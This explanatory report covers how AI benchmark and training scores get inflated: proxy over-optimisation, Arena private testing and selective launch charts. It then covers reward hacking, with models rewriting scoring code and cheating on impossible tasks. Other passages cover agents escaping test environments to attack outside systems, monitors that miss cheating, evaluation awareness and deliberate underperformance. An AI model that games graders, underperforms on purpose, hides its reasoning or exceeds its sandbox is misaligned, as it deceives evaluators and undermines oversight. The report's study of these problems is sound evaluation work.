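Among 100 candidates, there is probably no grading mistake, and the winner is excellent. Among 1,000, the winner is more likely than not to be a candidate that was graded wrongly, and its quality is then usually close to average. Among 10,000, the developer chooses the best of about ten wrongly graded candidates, so the winner's quality rises slightly again.

An imperfect proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a grader adds the same number of extra points to every answer, the highest scorer is still the best. But too many systems would then reach a pass mark.

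### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in a common method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to score highly on the reward model, which serves as a proxy for what people want.

Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

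The team then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's marks are used to change the language model itself. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The fitted curves are

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

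Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the original model. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. The constant α reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and β reflects how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own α and β, which can depend on the proxy's size and training data.

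With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt. The formula then predicted results with up to 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Gold scores were generally higher when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was little better than chance. Gao and colleagues think that most of the decline came from extremal failures, in which optimised answers became unlike those the proxy had learned from. Ordinary noise alone could not have made the gold score fall. People's choices between answers may also not match what they really want, a likely source of trouble that the experiment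 leaves out.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still over-optimise, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of answers is normally distributed. The gain in true quality is at most roughly

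σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the KL divergence the developer allows, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), there isn't enough data to support further optimisation, and the developer risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

More data raises this ceiling very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent. In experiments over that range, the best gold score closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

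Other recent work suggests that the gold score may level off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against proxies and measured

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

with both gains in standard deviations. This is the share of the apparent improvement that the gold score doesn't support, and it came to between 41 and 66 per cent. The gold score stopped rising but barely fell. Wang and colleagues credit a penalty for moving far from the original model, which Gao's team had left out of most of its experiments. When Gao's team did use one, it acted much like stopping early, so the two findings are compatible.

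A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked two models about some 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. Before being trained against a proxy, the models invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of cases. Training against a proxy that favoured confident specifics raised the rates to 97 and 100 per cent. Training against a different proxy cut them to 17 and 30 per cent, but the models then left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

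Developers also train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with rubrics. On one medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent about 240 steps into training and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72.

A better grader helps with some of this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader and a strong one, and checked both graders against a panel of three leading models. They measured how often all three panel models rejected a grader's judgement that a model had newly learned to satisfy a criterion. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Typical grading mistakes included giving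 full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

Using a strong grader did not compensate for what the rubric left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A developer who improves the grader without improving the criteria may measure the wrong qualities very accurately.

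### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

A developer can also optimise for a score without training on the benchmark, by making several versions of a model and publishing the best result. The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate each model's strength, allowing for the strength of its opponents, and ranks the models on a leaderboard.

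In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased model variants without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. Google had 10 on the site in the first three months of 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with independent, normally distributed noise in its score. The highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations of noise above the variants' true level. Testing more variants raises this figure to about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, without any improvement in the model.

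Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95 per cent intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, so the noise had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22.

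LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the intervals for the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

LMArena had a stronger case against the claim that private testing could add 100 points. That number came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores themselves. Their paper gives inconsistent gains: about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies noise of about 5 points. This is roughly half the noise in the Aya experiment, as expected if the Aya copies had received fewer votes. The likely gain is therefore much smaller than 100 points but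 large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is partly right, since real variants differ in quality. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, then by the earlier formula about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

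They also disagreed about training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model. The experiment is good evidence that training on one kind of prompt can raise scores on similar prompts, but it can't show how much any company gained on the live site.

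### How the Arena's rules changed

LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several variants, and that it published scores only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that LMArena had skipped the main issue, the incentive to submit dozens of models and keep only the best score.

The operators then changed how they present such scores. In May, LMArena (2025) introduced a rule that if more than ten models were tested privately in parallel, scores would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. In September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), LMArena dropped the threshold of ten and introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release.

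Collecting new votes is a good way to correct a lucky score, because the luck that helped a variant win doesn't carry over to new voters. If the old votes still count, the correction is gradual, and an equal number of new votes only halves the error.

A leaderboard score can mislead if the tested model differs from the one people can use, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a leaderboard's operators said in April 2025 that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 on their leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a developer who wants a score for an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it.

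Under those rules, developers can still test several private variants, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and limit each developer to a fixed number of variants at once, such as three. Without one of these changes, outsiders can't tell whether a score comes from one attempt or thirty.

### The choices behind a launch chart

Developers have similar freedom when they prepare the charts that accompany a new model. They choose the prompt, the tools the model may use, how much effort it puts into each task, and which benchmarks and rival models to include. Three prompts, two sets of tools and three effort settings already make 18 combinations.

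Even if none of these choices made any real difference, the best of 18 independent results on a 500-task test would be about 3.3 points too high, because a score near 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.8 points. In practice, all 18 runs use the same tasks, so some of the luck affects them all equally. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the excess falls to about 2.3 points, which is still as large as many of the leads that developers advertise.

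Many of these choices do make a real difference, and the main concern is then whether the comparison is fair. A chart might show a new model's score at its highest effort setting, with a tool for running code, beside a rival's score from a single plain attempt. Both scores could be accurate, but a buyer who can't afford the highest setting would learn little from them about which model to choose.

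Developers can mislead readers by choosing which benchmark results to publish, even if every comparison is fair. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance. Either developer could then publish a chart showing only the benchmarks its model won. Readers can trust such charts more when the developer names the benchmarks before running them, gives all the models the same tools and budget, and reports how many configurations it tried.

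Even a neutral host may leave some of these choices to the developer. Under Arena's April 2026 rules, for example, developers can choose the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for a publicly released model.

### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found evidence against repeated tuning as the explanation for image classifiers scoring 11 to 14 points lower on fresh images. Researchers had tuned classifiers on ImageNet for almost a decade, often comparing many settings on the same images. If selection inflates scores, that much tuning on one test set should make its scores unreliable.

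They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources and gave the people who labelled them the same instructions. They then divided the fall in accuracy into three parts:

fall in accuracy = effect of tuning to the old test + difference between the two kinds of images + chance

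With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about a point. If tuning were to blame, the newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same test. In fact they lost less. The results lie close to the lines

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10

with accuracy in per cent. Each point of progress on the old test therefore came with more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

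Moritz Hardt draws on results like these to argue that models' rankings can stay the same even when their scores change. If every model's new score depends on its old score in the same way, and higher old scores always lead to higher new ones, the order can't change. This is a serious argument against treating Goodhart's law as proof that popular benchmarks are useless.

A pass mark depends on the level of the score, so a model can pass on the old test and fail on the new one. According to the line relating ImageNet scores on the two tests, a model needs 90.3 per cent on the old test to reach 80 per cent on the new one. An evaluator could correct for the difference by raising the pass mark on the old test from 80 to 90.3 per cent, but would first have to build the new test to find that line.

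Rankings also become unreliable when some developers optimise much harder than others. Suppose model A has a true Arena score of 1200 and model B has 1210. If A's developer submits 27 identical copies, each with 11 points of noise, and B's developer submits one, A's best score will average about 1222 and usually rank above B's.

### Designing evaluations that are harder to game

Selecting the best of several results is especially dangerous when a system must reach a set score to be released. If the threshold is 80 per cent on 500 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 78 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of passing, as calculated earlier. If a developer tries ten such systems and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80 per cent.

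The simplest protection is to choose the best version on one set of tasks, then test it once against the pass mark on fresh tasks. This brings the chance of passing back down to 15 per cent. Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 80 helps even more, because each of the ten versions then has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing.

Testing with fresh tasks of the same kind doesn't stop a developer from focusing on that kind and neglecting everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. They assume that the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter in real use, while the developer may know of others. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no incentive to improve on anything outside it. The researchers prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee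 the best outcome for society under these conditions.

Their alternative is to draw tasks at random from a private set. A developer who doesn't know what the evaluator might ask does best by preparing for everything it considers possible. Even tasks the evaluator has never thought of can then receive attention, provided the developer suspects they might come up. If the evaluator draws a single task, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most

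4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, μ describes how much each task matters in real use, and π describes what the developer expects the evaluator to test. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when μ and π are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so this guarantee is informative only if the distance is below a quarter.

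A single task would make a very noisy test. More tasks reduce the noise but also reveal more about what the evaluator looks for. In the version of the game with repeated tests, the bound becomes

4B × m / (m + F)

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and F the number of tasks that matter. It stops being informative once m reaches a third of F. If 3,000 tasks matter, an evaluator who uses 20 in each round reaches that point after 50 rounds. One who uses 100 gets scores with less than half the noise but reaches it after only 10.

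Replacing used tasks with others of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer gradually learns the evaluator's habits. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that earlier tests missed, using outside feedback. The theory depends on developers thinking the evaluator may be well informed, and neither side can prepare for dangers they haven't imagined.

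Experiments with audits during training also support making checks unpredictable. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's mark with the gold score for some answers, and deducted points if the proxy had overrated them by too much. They varied how often they checked while keeping the expected penalty constant. Raising the share of audited answers from 2 to 20 per cent improved the trained model's win rate by about 4 points, while rare audits with large penalties were hardly better than none. When they audited only answers that exceeded a fixed suspicion threshold, slightly more answers than expected ended up just below it. Random audits worked as well for the same number of checks and gave the model no threshold to stay under.

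## When a model satisfies the grader without doing the task

Training can unintentionally teach a model to exploit its grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For coding and similar work, an automatic grader usually determines the reward, so a trick that gets past the grader earns as much as a real solution. AI researchers call this reward hacking. According to NIST, developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on such tricks.

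### Why training can favour a shortcut

An agent that can run commands, open files and browse the web has more ways to pass a test than a model that only writes an answer. If an honest attempt at a task passes 5 per cent of the time and a shortcut passes 50 per cent of the time, the shortcut earns a reward ten times as often, and training will strongly reinforce it once the model has tried it a few times.

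Developers can use a monitor to catch shortcuts and penalise them. If a pass earns 1 point, the monitor catches a share d of shortcuts and each one it catches costs c points, a shortcut earns on average

q(1 − d) − cd

Training still favours the shortcut if it earns more than p on average. With a penalty of 1 point and a monitor that catches 60 per cent of attempts, the shortcut earns an average of −0.4, so training discourages it. But a subtler shortcut that the monitor never catches still earns 0.5. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that penalties may teach models to cheat in ways that are harder to see. It suggests using the monitor to find faults in the grader and then fixing them.

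Shortcuts have the greatest advantage on tasks that the model can't do, where p is close to zero. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with 198 tasks that the company's models had never solved, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to pass the test, but the attack gained them no points. An outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research concluded that about 1,200 agents had helped each other cheat through an unauthorised message board, and that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

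OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code had become more common during the run, and training had rewarded them. This supports METR's view that a model that cheats on METR's tests, which give it no reward, presumably learned to cheat in training.

### Three ways to pass without doing the task

Some shortcuts use a loophole in what the task asks for or what the grader counts. In a well-known early case, an agent playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over and never finished the race. It can be hard to tell whether a model exploited a loophole or made a mistake. One METR task allows only a small set of programming operations, but its scorer doesn't always detect forbidden ones. Models often used them and scored very well. METR left this task out of its count of reward hacking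 because the models might have forgotten the rule.

A model may also find the answer in the test environment, where it shouldn't have been available. The environment for SWE-Bench Pro included each project's full history, which contained the accepted fix. The data company Datacurve judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each cheated in more than 12 per cent of the runs it reviewed, VentureBeat reported. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result.

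In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because of copied fixes, which changed the ranking. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests, according to The Decoder. Copying can't explain the whole change, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty.

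The most direct shortcut is to interfere with the grading. METR saw OpenAI's o3 replace part of a scoring program so that the program always reported a perfect result. In another task, o3 changed how the scorer compared answers so that any answer counted as correct. A model can also combine shortcuts in one run. When METR asked for a very fast piece of code, o3 retrieved the answer that the scorer had already computed and disabled a step needed to time the code properly.

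Many benchmarks let a model score well without doing the task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that the team built to exploit eight tests of AI agents. Without solving any tasks, it scored 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Because the team designed the agent to cheat, these scores show that the benchmarks can be exploited but don't measure how often ordinary models do so.

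### How often models cheat

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because models could read the whole scoring program. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different agent software.

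Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of the cheating. After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. METR also added instructions to a task, such as telling the model not to cheat, but these made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as research with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With only 20 runs of each wording, though, METR could easily have missed a reduction of about 20 percentage points.

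People who did METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. People also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

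Other evaluators define cheating differently. In its 2025 work, METR counted attempts to read answers that didn't exist, because they looked like a habit learned in training. Artificial Analysis's *Coding Agent Index Methodology* does not count it as cheating when an agent searches for the solution, finds nothing and then works it out. It also counts only attempts that would otherwise have passed. The same behavior could therefore give a model a high cheating rate under METR's definition and a low one under Artificial Analysis's.

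### Impossible tasks

Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by setting a task that no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and made the tests contradict the instructions. The "one-off" version changed the expected result of a single test, so that a function that should return 4 had to return 5. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The instructions told the model to follow the written description if it disagreed with the tests, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

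A language model wrote the contradictions, and some didn't work. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the project's real fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and discarded any task where either one passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Cheating was the only way to pass any of these tasks. Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, which gave them more opportunities to cheat than many benchmarks do. On ordinary tasks, a model that solved 80 per cent honestly and passed half of the rest by cheating would score 90 per cent, a gain of 10 points.

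Prompt wording greatly affected cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with a strict one, and o3's fell from more than 85 per cent to 33. METR found that instructions barely helped, but its instructions mostly told the model what not to do, whereas the strict prompt told it to stop and explain the fault if a test was wrong. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54 per cent of the time with the strict prompt. Letting it flag a task for a person and stop cut the rate to 9 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Models evidently cheat less when they can report that a task is impossible, but the size of the effect varies between them.

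*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives more recent rates of cheating on impossible tasks. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. On tasks that involved operating a computer, a similar prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

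OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible, and planted a second copy of the answer in a system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks legitimately.

A clean result on one such test may not carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

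### Catching cheats and closing loopholes

METR looked for cheating in two ways. On tasks without a maximum score, it examined runs with suspiciously high scores. Checking for high scores doesn't work when every success gets the same score, so on other tasks it had a language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs. In three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating, METR's staff read every run and found many more attempts, most of which were missed earlier because they failed.

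To estimate how many cases the language model missed, METR applied both methods to the same set of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. The high-score method found three cases and the language model found four, but only two of these were the same. The language model therefore found two thirds of the cases that the high-score method found. If it also found two thirds of all cases, there were about six in total, one of which both methods missed. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small, and it would be too low if some cheats were hard for both methods to spot.

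Monitors catch less cheating on complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on runs known to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks.

Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. METR designed one, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR then reviewed some of the highest-scoring cases and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. This method will work less well if models stop writing such reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

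Evaluators can also remove the opportunity to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance, though it didn't stop cheats that work without editing a test. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes withholding the project history until grading and blocking access to GitHub during the run. The centre cautions that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test.

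Artificial Analysis tries to prevent cheating and also checks for it. During grading, the version of Terminal-Bench it uses runs an agent's code in a separate process with fewer privileges, so the code can't easily interfere with the grader. A language model then reads the full record of every attempt that passes, and any attempt it flags as cheating scores zero.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

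Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes n = 100 attempts, of which H = 50 pass with no sign of cheating and C = 20 pass through detected cheating. The table compares three scoring rules, with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column. The time horizon here is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

| Detected cheating counts as | Formula | Example score | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
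|---|---|---|---|
| Success | (H + C) / n | 70% | More than 270 hours |
| Failure | H / n | 50% | 11.3 hours |
| Nothing (excluded) | H / (n − C) | 62.5% | 71 hours |

With a pass mark of 60 per cent, the model in the example would fail if cheating counts as failure and pass under the other two rules. Counting cheating as success measures only whether the model can get past the grader. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard method, measures honest performance fairly but may underestimate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the tasks where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others. That is usually too generous, since models gain more from cheating on tasks that are hard for them.

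GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, it had no data on several long tasks, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted those attempts as failures, the interval still ran from 5 to 40 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

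A fourth option is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. Anthropic did this in 2026 after investigating Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. An improved detection system flagged 11 more answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent, whereas counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. When Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 5 of 11 answers were still right, and the score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent.

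Among the single-agent results, Anthropic rechecked only each model's best-scoring setup. It marked the newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 0.71. The other single-agent scores may still include such answers.

All these rules correct only for cheating that someone detects. If the monitor in the example catches 65 per cent of successful cheats and found 20, there were about 31 in total. About 11 of the 50 apparently honest passes are therefore cheats too, and the honest score is 39 per cent. If the monitor catches only 42 per cent, the honest score is about 22 per cent. A better monitor can therefore lower a model's score without any change in the model, as happened with BrowseComp.

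### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell from the task that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI treats it as part of a broader category, metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it has been given. Such a model might follow every rule during the test, but that would be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

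Developers measure a model's awareness of being tested mainly by searching its chain of thought for signs of it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence either way, because of the model's awareness and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

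The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of test runs, recognises the test in a share a of them, and never misbehaves when it does. Its rate in the remaining runs is

1% / (1 − a)

If the model recognises half the tests, the rate is 2 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of the tests but says so in only half of all tests, the rate is 20 per cent, but an evaluator who trusts the chain of thought will still estimate 2 per cent.

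Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are simulated, the results exaggerate the danger in real use. AISI is still studying this, but notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then attacked it.

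A version of this problem arises with impossible tasks, because a model may suspect that the task is impossible on purpose. OpenAI found a good deal of metagaming in its test with the planted answer, and Astra's metagaming seemed to be mostly about that possibility. Astra's perfect record on the test is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears.

More realistic tests help reduce how often models voice awareness of being tested. OpenAI used its method of simulating deployment to run Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. Astra voiced awareness in 9.6 per cent of these runs and Sol in 2.8 per cent, much less than in Apollo's tests. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. The difference was 57 per cent when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness. Voiced awareness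 therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although either model may have been aware without saying so.

A model that recognises a test of its abilities might do badly on purpose. METR (2026) reports that it has improved its automated monitors to catch deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this.

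METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell whether this has happened from an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

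## How benchmark scores compare with results in real use

If a benchmark has sound tasks, an accurate grader and no cheating, its score shows how well a system handled the cases in the benchmark. Real users give the system different cases, and they may judge its work by a stricter standard than the grader did. They also have to describe the problem and decide whether to take the system's advice, and most benchmarks don't test these steps. The score also becomes a less reliable guide to real use over time, because the cases change and people work differently once they have the tool.

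Researchers have studied these effects most closely in medicine and software. A careful study takes months to run and publish, so most results concern models that developers have since replaced.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases that people used to build or test a system and the cases it meets in use. Its simplest form is a change in the mix. If cases of type k make up a share w of the total, and the system succeeds on a share s of them, its overall score is

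w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Suppose a system gets 95 per cent of routine cases right and 50 per cent of complex ones. It will score 86 per cent on a test where 80 per cent of cases are routine, but 68 per cent in a workplace where only 40 per cent are. A buyer can correct for the difference if the developer publishes a score for each type of case. The correction doesn't work if the workplace has types of case that the test lacked, or if the system does worse on the same type of case in a new place.

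Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of health-records software, released a model that rates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, much lower than the company had reported.

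Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis in a study that Epic disputed. Epic and the study used different standards of success. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* accepted Epic's analysis but objected to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes alone. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

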